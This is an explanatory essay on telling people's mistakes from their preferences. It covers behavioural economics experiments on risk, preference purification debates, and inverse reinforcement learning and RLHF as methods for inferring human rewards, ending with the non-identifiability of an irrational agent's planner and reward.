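The researchers checked for misunderstandings by having people fill in a table of the possible payments and their probabilities for each option. People made errors in only 11% of the tables for risky tasks. Those who filled in the tables correctly took the certain amount 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who did not, and they also showed a larger common ratio effect. By this test, neither pattern comes from misunderstanding. But a correct table doesn't rule out other kinds of mistake. In the riskless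 tasks, where the researchers knew the right answer, people had filled in the table correctly for a quarter of their wrong choices.

The two broader tests led to opposite conclusions. People took the certain amount 43% of the time when they reported confidence below 50 out of 100, and 78% of the time otherwise. An analyst who discarded the low-confidence choices as flawed would conclude that failing to avoid small risks is a mistake. An analyst who relied on pattern matching would conclude that avoiding them is the mistake, because people behaved similarly in the riskless tasks. There, they chose the plainly stated amount over the formula 64% of the time, although it was better only half the time, and showed a "common ratio effect" of 14 percentage points, close to the 17 points in the risky tasks.

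### Why the verdicts conflict

The confidence test fails because people can doubt a choice without thinking they chose badly. Bernheim and colleagues gave 600 new subjects eight possible reasons for doubt, each with an example, and asked how much each applied. For half of the risky choices, the most important reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Someone who takes a gamble knows they may win nothing, even if they are sure the gamble was worth taking. That explains why confidence was higher for the certain amount.

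Only 22% of the risky choices had a top-rated reason that pointed to a flaw in the decision, such as misreading the options or using an unreliable shortcut, compared with 52% in the riskless tasks. The same question about confidence therefore measured different things in the two settings.

More careful wording helped only partly. Enke and colleagues ask people how certain they are that a choice is their best decision, given their preferences and the available information. With this question, 38% of the risky choices had a top-rated reason that implied a flaw. The finding that uncertain people respond less to wages or odds may still hold, because it concerns what uncertainty predicts, but it does not show that the person would want each uncertain choice corrected.

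The problem with pattern matching was that many people thought the riskless tasks involved risk, so they applied their usual caution where it made no sense. The researchers tried several ways to remove this confusion. The table gives the share of choices for the certain amount in the risky tasks and for the plainly stated amount in the riskless ones. A person who maximised expected winnings would choose these amounts 50% of the time in both.

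| Condition | Risky | Riskless |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in the tables after choosing | 76% | 64% |
| Filled in the tables before choosing | 74% | 55% |
| Saw a display like Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| Saw the same display with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |

Clearer instructions nearly eliminated the pattern in the riskless tasks but hardly changed it in the risky ones. The tables people filled in before choosing provide more direct evidence. People chose the plain amount 71% of the time when their tables showed they had mistaken a riskless task for a risky one, and 53% of the time when they had recognised that there was no risk.

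Some of what remained came from people who didn't trust their own arithmetic. In a further experiment with 375 people, the researchers varied which of two riskless options required a calculation. When option B was worth more, people chose it 93% of the time if only option A required a calculation and 84% of the time if only B did. Others may have imagined the formula as a gamble to avoid working it out. Neither response would mean that their caution about real gambles was a mistake.

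Oprea argued that errors in the training questions identify inattentive people, who take shortcuts in every task. If so, attentive people should also depart less from expected value in real lotteries. Bernheim and colleagues found the opposite. Subjects who made no errors took the certain amount 77% of the time, compared with 71% for those who made errors. But in Oprea's data, subjects who made errors showed somewhat stronger anomalies in lotteries. The type of task may explain the difference. Careless answers on a price list tend towards the middle, which exaggerates the fourfold pattern, while careless choices between two options tend towards 50%, which hides risk aversion.

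These experiments remove one reason for calling small-stakes caution a mistake, but do not establish that it is a preference. In one of them, 82% of people said they had used arithmetic in the riskless tasks, but only 48% said so for the risky ones. If people compare lotteries by a rough impression of the amounts, noise in that impression could make them cautious, and that noise would disappear when they worked out a formula exactly. People who do well in the riskless task may therefore still make errors in the risky one. The results cover only small-stakes caution and the common ratio effect, so they do not show how much of the loss aversion in Oprea's experiment was a mistake.

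### Asking people to revise their choices

Researchers can show people their inconsistencies and ask what they want to do about them, instead of looking for signs of error. Leonard Savage did this to himself. The economist Maurice Allais had given him two choices between lotteries, and Savage's answers violated the independence axiom. After thinking it through, he changed one answer and wrote that he had corrected an error.

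Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied this question in an experiment with real payments. They first used coloured circles to explain six axioms and asked participants whether they wanted each one to determine a choice for them. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C would automatically receive A instead of C. Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time. To check that participants weren't agreeing to everything, the researchers also offered reversed axioms, such as a rule that would select C over A in the same case. Participants accepted these about 10% of the time.

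Next, people chose between lotteries in problems that made violations likely. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who had not. The researchers then showed people each conflict between their choices and an axiom they had accepted, and let them change either, both or neither. In 47% of cases people changed their choices to fit the axiom, and in 13% they gave up the axiom. In just over a third, they left the conflict as it was.

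These results suggest that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. However, an ordinary axiom can look more attractive next to an absurd reversed one than it would on its own. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, removed the reversed axioms and displayed the lotteries so that people could see what each would pay in the same circumstances. They also let people revisit all their choices, not only those that conflicted with an axiom. About 25% of the observed patterns were violations with a clear interpretation, and nearly 70% of those were intentional, meaning that people kept the choices and did not endorse the axiom in the end.

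One of their problems shows why someone might do this. A random number determines which column applies:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first is therefore better by any standard that considers only amounts and probabilities. Yet someone who picks the first may get nothing and see that the second would have paid €30, whereas someone who picks the second can miss out on at most €21. In an earlier experiment with prizes of £10 and £3, 42% of 90 subjects chose the second lottery. A person who wants to avoid regret has a reason to choose it, although economists disagree about whether it is a good reason.

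The two experiments differ in their axioms, displays and rules for classifying people, so they estimate different quantities. But they show that the share of violations people call mistakes depends on how researchers present the alternatives. Both also give the later decision more weight than the earlier one. That is reasonable if people learned something in between, but someone may also change an answer to look consistent.

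### What response times can reveal

Revision requires people's cooperation, but a method that Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer developed in *Time Will Tell* (2021) needs only a record of what people chose and how long they took. The method relies on the common finding that people decide faster when one option seems much better than the other.

Choice frequencies alone can be misleading. Take a woman who chooses A over B 70% of the time. On those occasions A seems better to her by 1 unit, but on the other 30% B seems better by 3 units. If these impressions vary randomly around her true valuation, then the true difference is their average:

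0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

So she slightly prefers B, although she usually picks A. Her response times contain a clue, because she chooses B quickly and A slowly.

The test compares the choices she has made by each point in time. If, for every time limit t, she has chosen A within t at least as often as she has chosen B within t, then she prefers A or is indifferent. To see why, let v be how much better A seems at a given moment. She chooses A within the limit when v is above some threshold k, and B within the limit when v is below −k. The condition therefore means that v is above k at least as often as it is below −k, for every k. The average of v can be written as

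average of v = ∫ [P(v > k) − P(v < −k)] dk, for k from 0 to infinity

Nothing inside the integral is negative, so the average cannot be negative. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the noise except that its average is zero. The woman in the example fails the test for A because her quickest choices are all for B. She also fails the test for B because she chooses A more often overall. The method therefore gives no answer, which is better than inferring the wrong one from her choice frequencies.

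The assumption that noise averages zero is a strong one when the purpose is to find mistakes. If Ben always underestimates the value of a gamble by the same amount, the method will count his error as a preference. It can separate preferences from random error but cannot detect bias. A fast answer may also come from very little thought instead of a clear preference. Oprea found that people who decided quickly showed stronger anomalies in both lotteries and mirrors.

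### Discarding the flawed choices

Behavioural welfare economics uses tests like these to judge which policies make people better off. The analyst removes the choices that a test marks as flawed and treats the rest, called the welfare-relevant domain, as evidence of what the person values. Passing one test doesn't prove that a choice is sound, since another test may exclude it.

Bernheim and colleagues worry more about tests that reject good choices than about tests that miss bad ones. An analyst can add another test to catch the bad choices, but a government that discards a good one may overrule someone who knew what they were doing. The confidence and matching tests did badly by this standard because both would have rejected many choices for reasons unrelated to the quality of those choices.

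The choices that remain may still conflict. For example, many employees stay in a pension plan if their employer enrols them automatically, but do not join if they have to sign up. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule for such cases. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If an employee stays in the plan when enrolled automatically but does not join when she has to sign up, the rule does not rank the two options. If the analyst finds that she never read the sign-up form and discards that choice, the rule may then rank them, but the ranking depends on the evidence for discarding the choice.

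Other economists try to reconstruct the preferences behind flawed choices. In 2001, Wakker, Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto proposed that analysts fit prospect theory to a person's choices, remove the effects of probability weighting and loss aversion, and base their advice on the remaining utilities. Critics call this preference purification. It assumes that people have consistent preferences beneath the distortions.

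### Is there a rational agent inside?

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject that assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that behavioural welfare economists implicitly picture each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, the shell distorts the inner agent's preferences, and the economist's job is to recover them.

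Infante and colleagues use the example of Joe, a cafeteria customer who tends to take whichever of cake or fruit is displayed more prominently. An economist trying to purify his preferences would ask what he would choose with full information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues reply that these powers might not produce an answer. Joe may know everything relevant about cake and fruit and still feel more like eating cake when he sees it first. He reasons from the desires he has, and reasoning can't determine which desires he should feel. Unless some principle of rationality forbids his desires from depending on the display, a perfect reasoner with Joe's psychology might also choose cake in one cafeteria and fruit in another, and the economist would have no error to remove.

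The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct errors without believing in an inner rational agent. Suppose Joe, who is allergic to nuts, chooses cake over fruit without knowing that the cake contains nuts. His choice is a mistake even if he has no settled ranking of cake and fruit in general. Bernheim also accepts that people may form a judgment only when a decision requires one. His approach needs them to understand the decision they face, and the cautious rule he developed with Rangel can leave options unranked.

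These replies work for mistakes about facts, but they leave much of the critics' objection unanswered in other cases. If Joe understands both desserts and still chooses according to how they are displayed, the cautious rule does not determine which he should have, and a government that wants to rearrange the cafeteria cannot appeal to his true preference. In the revision experiments, some subjects changed their choices once they saw an inconsistency, as we would expect if they had made a correctable mistake. But many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects left the conflict alone even when they could easily have resolved it, which is hard to explain if each of them had a settled preference.

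Sugden's alternative, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is to value people's opportunities to get whatever they may come to want, whether or not those wants are consistent. By this standard, a cafeteria that offers both desserts does better than one that hides the cake for Joe's own good, and nobody has to guess his true preference. The approach is less helpful when people misunderstand their options, because adding a badly explained pension plan gives them an opportunity they may use to harm themselves.

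### Preferences as a target for AI

A similar dispute has arisen over AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers commonly train these systems on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and many researchers describe the goal as satisfying human preferences. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) call this the preferentist approach and argue against it in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

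They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value and why. Two users may both prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, one because she values honesty and the other because he is in a hurry. They rank the answers the same way, but they may want very different things from a medical diagnosis. Some values may also be impossible to place on a single scale. Someone torn between a career in medicine and one in music may still be torn after the hospital offers another $100 a year. If she had been exactly indifferent, the raise would have made her choose medicine. Her preferences are incomplete, and a utility function that gives each career one number misrepresents them.

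Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also dispute that a rational agent must maximise expected utility, and point out that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They therefore propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. An AI tutor, for example, would aim to meet standards of good teaching, even when a student would rather have the homework answers.

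This proposal goes further than Infante and colleagues, who only deny that purified preferences exist, because it replaces preferences as the goal. It also avoids deciding whether the student's wish for quick answers is a mistake or a real preference, since good teaching would rule out simply handing over answers in either case. But the people who negotiate the standards can misunderstand what they are agreeing to, just as subjects misunderstood Oprea's boxes. Within its role, a tutor also still has to work out whether a student who asks to skip a chapter already knows the material, finds it dull or has misjudged how hard the exam will be.

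## How are preferences inferred from behaviour?

Observers cannot see preferences directly, so they have to infer them from behaviour. The usual method is to assume a reward function, predict how someone with that reward function would behave, compare the prediction with what the person did, and revise the reward function until the two agree. The prediction requires a planner, the process, rational or not, that turns a person's reward function into a policy.

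Suppose a commuter can save 10 minutes by taking a toll road. She takes it on 80% of days when the toll is $3 and on 50% of days when it is $5. An observer who wants to know what a minute is worth to her assumes softmax choice with β = 0.69 per dollar and starts with a guess of 30 cents. The time saved would then be worth $3, and she would take the toll road on 50% of days when the toll is $3 and 20% when it is $5. Both predictions are too low. At 50 cents a minute, the predictions rise to 80% and 50%, which match her observed choices.

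The observer could infer both β and the value of the commuter's time from her choices at two tolls. She is indifferent at $5, so the 10 minutes are worth $5 to her, and her response to the lower toll shows how sensitive she is to money. One toll would not have been enough to separate the two, because taking the road on 80% of days at $3 fits both someone who values time highly but chooses erratically and someone who values it less but chooses carefully.

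When a person makes a sequence of choices, each guess about their preferences takes much more work to test. The observer has to solve the person's whole planning problem, for example with Bellman's equation, before predicting a single choice.

### Two fields, one formula

Economists call this kind of inference dynamic discrete choice. John Rust developed it in a 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines of city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust looked for the maintenance and replacement costs that best explained Zurcher's decisions.

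If Zurcher is modelled as a perfectly rational planner, almost any set of costs would give zero probability to a record in which he replaced one engine and kept another with the same mileage. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher knew things the observer did not, such as how an engine sounded that day. These hidden considerations add a Gumbel-distributed random term to each option's reward, which again leads to softmax choice.

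The random parts also change how the agent values the future. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing optimally, then before the agent sees the random parts, the state is worth

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

where the sum runs over the available actions. With β = 1 and two actions worth 10 each, the state is worth 10.69, because the agent will be able to take whichever action looks better at the time.

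Economists infer preferences partly to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has little record of what happens when the tax falls. Researchers estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the high tax, then simulated their choices under lower taxes.

Computer scientists approached the problem from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. They looked for rewards that would make an expert's behaviour optimal, but many reward functions meet that condition. If every outcome is worth zero, for example, all behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore chose the rewards under which the expert's behaviour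 beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected that real demonstrations are noisy and that experts care about things the observer hasn't measured.

An alternative, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), starts with averages that the observer can measure, such as the number of minutes and left turns per trip for a driver. Many policies would produce the same averages, and the method selects the most random of them so that it assumes as little as possible beyond the data. This policy is again softmax, for much the same mathematical reason that softmax follows from a penalty on processing information. To find the rewards, a computer starts with a guess, works out the softmax policy for it and predicts the averages. If it predicts five left turns per trip and the driver actually makes two, it lowers the reward for left turns and tries again.

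Rawat and Rust show that the 2010 version of this method is nearly identical to Rust's model, with the same choice probabilities and the same equation for V. Economists usually attribute the randomness in choices to tastes that the observer cannot see, and count those tastes towards the person's welfare, while IRL researchers more often treat it as suboptimal behaviour. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, does so explicitly. Maximum-entropy IRL can also be read as giving the agent a taste for randomness itself, although Rawat and Rust doubt that people have one.

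The same record of choices and the same β can support opposite conclusions about policy, depending on why the choices vary. Suppose a government bans the worse option for the person who chooses an option worth 10 over one worth 8 on 70% of occasions. If her choices reflect changing tastes, having both options is worth about 10.84 to her, so the ban leaves her worse off by 0.84. If the 30% are errors, she gets only 9.4 on average from having both, so the ban leaves her better off by 0.6.

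Sequences of choices can provide some evidence about which explanation is right. A driver might choose between a road to a single route worth 10 and a road to a junction with two routes, each worth 10. If her tastes vary as in Rust's model and β is 1, the junction is worth 10.69 and she chooses it two-thirds of the time. In Bayesian IRL, she plans as if she will make no errors later, so both roads are worth 10 and she takes each half the time.

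### Preferences for routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) is probably the largest published application of IRL to real behaviour. The states are about 200 million road segments, and the data include 110 million training trips by people using the app's navigation. The existing method ranked routes by predicted travel time plus penalties that engineers set by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The researchers replaced it with a reward function of 360 million parameters.

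To test the result, they counted how often the recommended route exactly matched the one a traveller took. The inferred rewards raised the match rate by 15.9% for cars, from about 43% of trips to 50%, and by 24.1% for mopeds and other two-wheelers. Most of the improvement came from using a more detailed reward function. In nine test cities, a simple set of rewards matched 45.5% of car trips, while one that could also give each road segment its own reward matched 50.3%.

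The choice of planner mattered much less. The best one assumed that drivers choose randomly among routes for the next 10 steps and follow the best path after that, but it beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many paths nearby and approximate the rest, but such a small difference is weak evidence of how drivers think.

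A reward can also improve the match to behaviour without reflecting a preference. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the method gave the gated segment a large positive reward. This improved the recommendations by offsetting the map's error, even though drivers weren't choosing the road for its gate. Some of the travellers were presumably also following routes the app had already suggested, since they were using navigation.

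### What a rational agent's behaviour leaves open

Even if the agent is perfectly rational apart from the random term, and the observer has unlimited data, many reward functions fit equally well. Doubling every reward and halving β, for example, predicts the same choices. In the toll example, money fixed the scale. The choices in any one state also depend only on the differences in value between its actions, so if everything available on a Monday became 5 points better, the person would make the same choices on Mondays.

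In a sequence, an observer can also move rewards from one moment to another. Suppose drivers cross a bridge because it is on the quickest route. The observer could instead give them 5 points for turning towards the bridge and take away 5 points when they drive off it. Ignoring discounting, everyone who makes the turn gains and loses the same amount, so the predicted behaviour is the same. In general, for any function h of the state, the rewards

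r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected h(next state) − h(s)

lead to the same policy as r. Ng and colleagues called this reward shaping in 1999. The difference appears when the world changes. If the bridge closes and the turn now leads to a long detour, drivers with the altered rewards would still get 5 points for turning and never lose them. An observer who relied on those rewards would wrongly predict that many drivers will take the detour.

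Behaviour can also leave it unclear how much a person discounts the future. A woman who runs on 80% of mornings may dislike running but care about her future health, or she may enjoy running and care little about the future. Rawat and Rust point out that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability always fits the behaviour perfectly. With β = 1, this gives running a reward of −0.22 and staying in bed −1.61. Under these rewards every future morning has a value of zero, so the fit is equally good whether she is patient or impatient.

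Researchers can infer a unique set of rewards by adding assumptions or observing the agent in more situations. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in every state. In a study of serialised fiction, for example, researchers assumed that a reader who gave up on a story received no further reward from it. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing an agent in two environments can determine its rewards up to a constant, if its actions have sufficiently different effects in each. Their result assumes that the discount factor is known.

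Most of these methods also assume that the agent correctly understands what its actions will do. If researchers already know the reward, they can infer the agent's beliefs instead. Professional tennis players presumably want to win their service games, so Axel Anderson and colleagues used the direction of serves to estimate what the players believed about their chances. The researchers concluded that the players' mistakes came from distorted beliefs.

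### The doughnut shop

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) notes that softmax choice can account for departures from the best choice only if they are not systematic. Some researchers have therefore built particular human limitations into the planner.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a woman, Alice, who sets off towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to her starting point, so she should have gone there if she wanted a doughnut all along. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. A model that assumes rational choice with random errors infers from where she ended up that she loves doughnuts, and attributes her route to error.

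The alternative planner uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is worth only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Let k be 1, and suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice and the café 14. The near branch is 3 steps away, the shop on her route 4, and the café 6. At the start, the discounted values are:

- near branch: 6/4 = 1.5
- shop on the route: 6/5 = 1.2
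- café: 14/7 = 2

So she heads for the café. At the door of the second shop, the doughnut is worth its full 6, while the café, still 2 steps away, is worth 14/3 (about 4.7). She goes into the shop, although the café's full value is more than twice the doughnut's. On this account, she gave in to temptation and may regret it.

Economists would call Alice naive because she did not foresee changing her mind. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, meaning she knows that she would give in. She can take a detour that reaches the café in 8 steps without passing the shop. This is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, more than either doughnut shop, so Beth walks further to avoid temptation.

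Evans and colleagues wrote these planners as short programs and used a computer to compare many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness. In one test, a person chose doughnuts on two walks and took the detour to the café on a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the detour to noise. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is indistinguishable from an even split, but it suggests that people don't simply count which option someone chooses most often.

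Ignorance can explain the same walks. Alice may not have known about the near branch, and Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. When people didn't know what the walker had chosen before or how much the walker knew, they tended to favour explanations like these, and so did the program. They favoured temptation when they had seen the walker go to the café before and knew that the walker was well informed.

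The walkers were imaginary, so the experiments could show only that the program's inferences somewhat resemble those people make. The program also treats the undiscounted values as the person's real preferences. Alice's choice at the door is a mistake only if her initial ranking reflects what she really prefers, and her behaviour can't establish that.

### Agents that stop planning early

People also fail because they haven't thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes a planner that explores a limited number of possible situations, follows the most promising partial plan and then plans again. The limit varies randomly, so the planner looks further ahead at some times than at others.

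One test problem is a maze of locked doors, where each key works once and the agent wants one of three gems. In one case, the agent uses its only key to get closer to the blue gem, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, and can no longer reach the gem. A perfect planner who wanted the blue gem would never have done this, so an observer who assumes perfect planning would rule out the correct goal. An observer who assumes limited planning can recognise a reasonable but shortsighted attempt to reach the blue gem.

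Eight people watched ten such attempts, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgments correlated more strongly with the new method's (0.89) than with Bayesian IRL's (0.51). When an agent turned back to fetch a key, people revised their guesses about its goal, but Bayesian IRL's guesses often stayed the same, because softmax noise makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its own steps by accident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues preset the amount of noise in Bayesian IRL, which may have put it at a disadvantage. In a further test, five people pursued assigned goals in the maze and in a game of spelling words with blocks. Three-quarters of the way through, the new method's best guess was correct 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the spelling game.

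Assuming limited planning also reduces the observer's computation, because the observer only has to extend a few partial plans as the agent moves, rather than solve the whole problem for every possible goal. However, the method needs a list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes this requirement by proposing goals as clues appear. If someone has stacked the letter I on the letter N, for example, its method might propose that they are spelling "pink".

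How much a person plans can also be inferred from their behaviour. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that softmax choice depends on how good an option is but not on how hard it is to find. Suppose someone takes the better of two exits in a simple maze, but takes the worse one in a second maze where the better exit is equally far away but harder to find. Softmax predicts the same behaviour in both mazes. Jacob and colleagues instead assume that the person searches for some number of steps and then stops, and they estimate this number together with the rewards. The calculation is manageable for searches that can stop at any time with a usable answer, because one long run also provides the results of all the shorter ones.

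In simulated mazes, the researchers' method predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for softmax. It also recovered how far ahead each agent had searched. But the researchers had generated the data with the same planner they used to interpret it, so the method was likely to do well.

In a harder test, on human chess, the method predicted 44.17% of moves, barely more than the 43.77% for an existing method that estimates how much players rely on calculation instead of habit. The estimated amount of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, which suggests that it reflects real differences in how much players search. Because chess players are known to want to win, the experiment shows that researchers can estimate how much people think when their goal is known, but not that they can infer the goal and the amount of thinking together.

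### Drivers who overlook things

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models limited attention. Its planner selects a few objects to think about, balancing the benefit of a better plan against the effort of keeping more objects in mind. It then plans perfectly in a simplified world that contains only those objects. The selection can also be biased. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may pay too little attention to ice.

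The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases on a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. From the drivers' routes, they could estimate biases about ice and cones well, but biases about parked cars less well, because hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers usually noticed the cars whatever their bias. In a more realistic simulator with ten scenes from recorded traffic, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate a simulated driver's biases.

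Banerjee and colleagues also used standard IRL to model a driver who overlooked ice, allowing for the possibility that the driver enjoyed driving on it. The model fit poorly. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, whereas the fitted one mostly crossed only the first and sometimes failed to reach the destination. Attributing a false preference to someone can therefore misdescribe their behaviour as well as what they want. However, the researchers assumed that they knew the drivers' true rewards, and they did not test the method on human drivers. An observer of real people would have to infer both what they want and what they overlook from the same record, without knowing whether the assumed model of planning is right.

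### Learning from human comparisons

Developers of language models infer preferences in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program, called a reward model, gives each answer a score r, and the usual assumption is that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is softmax choice with two options. Training adjusts the scores until they predict people's judgments as well as possible, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If 75% of people prefer A and β is 1, A should score about 1.1 points more than B. As in the other cases, the comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change the predictions.

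The assumption works well if people's errors are random, but not if they are biased. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 75% of the people who supply the training data make this mistake, the wrong answer gets the higher score, whatever the value of β. It leads by 1.1 points with β = 1 and by 11 with β = 0.1.

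Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore give each judgment its own β. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k[θ − D]))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a judgment with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. At the start of training, when the two answers have equal scores, the first judgment moves the scores about 20 times as much as the second. One trustworthy judgment can then outweigh three suspect ones.

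The main test used questions designed to trigger 29 different biases. For each question, three-quarters of the training judgments favoured the biased answer. The language model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time before this training and 67.6% afterwards. When trained with a fixed β instead, it gave the right answer less than 2% of the time, because it had learned the majority's mistakes. The training judgments were simulated, so the experiment does not show how often real people make such mistakes or how well the method would detect them.

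The improvement also depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where it did little better than chance, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues helped the judge by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which it was usually wrong, then reversing its verdicts for those biases.

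Each of these questions had an answer that the researchers could treat as correct, but many human preferences have no such answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model decides which of a person's judgments to discount, but argue that they discount judgments only where decades of psychological research have found that people choose less rationally. That research describes people in general, so a judge trained to recognise loss aversion would probably discount Ann's refusal of the coin flip as well as Ben's, although only Ben had misjudged what the bet was worth.

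## Can preferences be recovered when the agent's errors are unknown?

Researchers can correct for a bias they know about. Often they don't know the bias, and then they have to infer a person's planner and reward function together from the same behaviour. Suppose Carl leaves home at 8:00 every morning for an 8:10 train, although the walk takes 12 minutes. His neighbours would conclude that he wants to catch the train and underestimates the walk, but many other combinations of aims and errors fit his behaviour equally well.

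### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair, a planner p and a reward function R. The pair fits if p turns R into the person's policy. They assume the observer knows that policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have not yet occurred. Even so, every possible reward function belongs to some pair that fits. The one-line proof pairs each reward function with a planner that outputs the person's policy whatever reward function it receives.

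Several strange pairs fit Carl perfectly:

- He gets a reward of 1 for whatever he actually does at each moment and 0 for anything else. A greedy planner takes the highest immediate reward.
- Every outcome is worth zero to him. His planner ignores rewards and produces his usual routine.
- He gets −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else. An anti-rational planner always picks the lowest immediate reward.
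- He wants to miss the train, but his planner reverses his aims before acting on them. He therefore tries to catch it, and underestimates the walk.

The last method works for any agent. If p and R produce a policy, −p and −R produce the same policy, because −p treats every reward function as its negative and the two reversals cancel.

An assistant would treat Carl very differently depending on which of these explanations it acted on. Under the first, he already does the best thing at every moment and needs no help. Under the second, nothing the assistant does matters to him. Under the last, the assistant should make sure he misses the train.

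Further observation cannot show which pair is correct, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with the more familiar ambiguities in IRL. Some of those are harmless, like the scale of the rewards, and the others disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. Watching Carl in more environments would not help, because the observer is already assumed to know his full policy.

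An assistant that cannot rule out any reward function also cannot protect itself by being cautious. Suppose it follows a policy worth v under some reward function r, where the best policy is worth M and the worst is worth m. Its regret, the value lost by not following the best policy, is M − v. If the person's reward function were −r instead, the worst policy would become the best, and the regret would be v − m. The two regrets add up to

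(M − v) + (v − m) = M − m

so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Now let r be the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the behaviour will give it at least half the largest regret possible.

Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved this bound in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. In the 2018 reviews published by NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, a referee objected that the bound was therefore not new and considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution.

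### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The pairs that describe Carl as a bundle of reflexes, or as a man working against himself, look contrived, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to exclude them.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They argue that no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because running the pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy. A few extra lines, such as "reward 1 if the action matches the policy, otherwise 0", turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the first three strange pairs. Those pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair that fits can be.

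The explanation Carl's neighbours would give is probably more complex. The shortest program for his policy may well contain something like a planner and something like a reward function, but we can't tell from his behaviour which part is which, so the neighbours' explanation has to include that extra information. In a common version of the preference for simplicity, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so one that needs 20 more bits than a rival starts out about a million times less likely.

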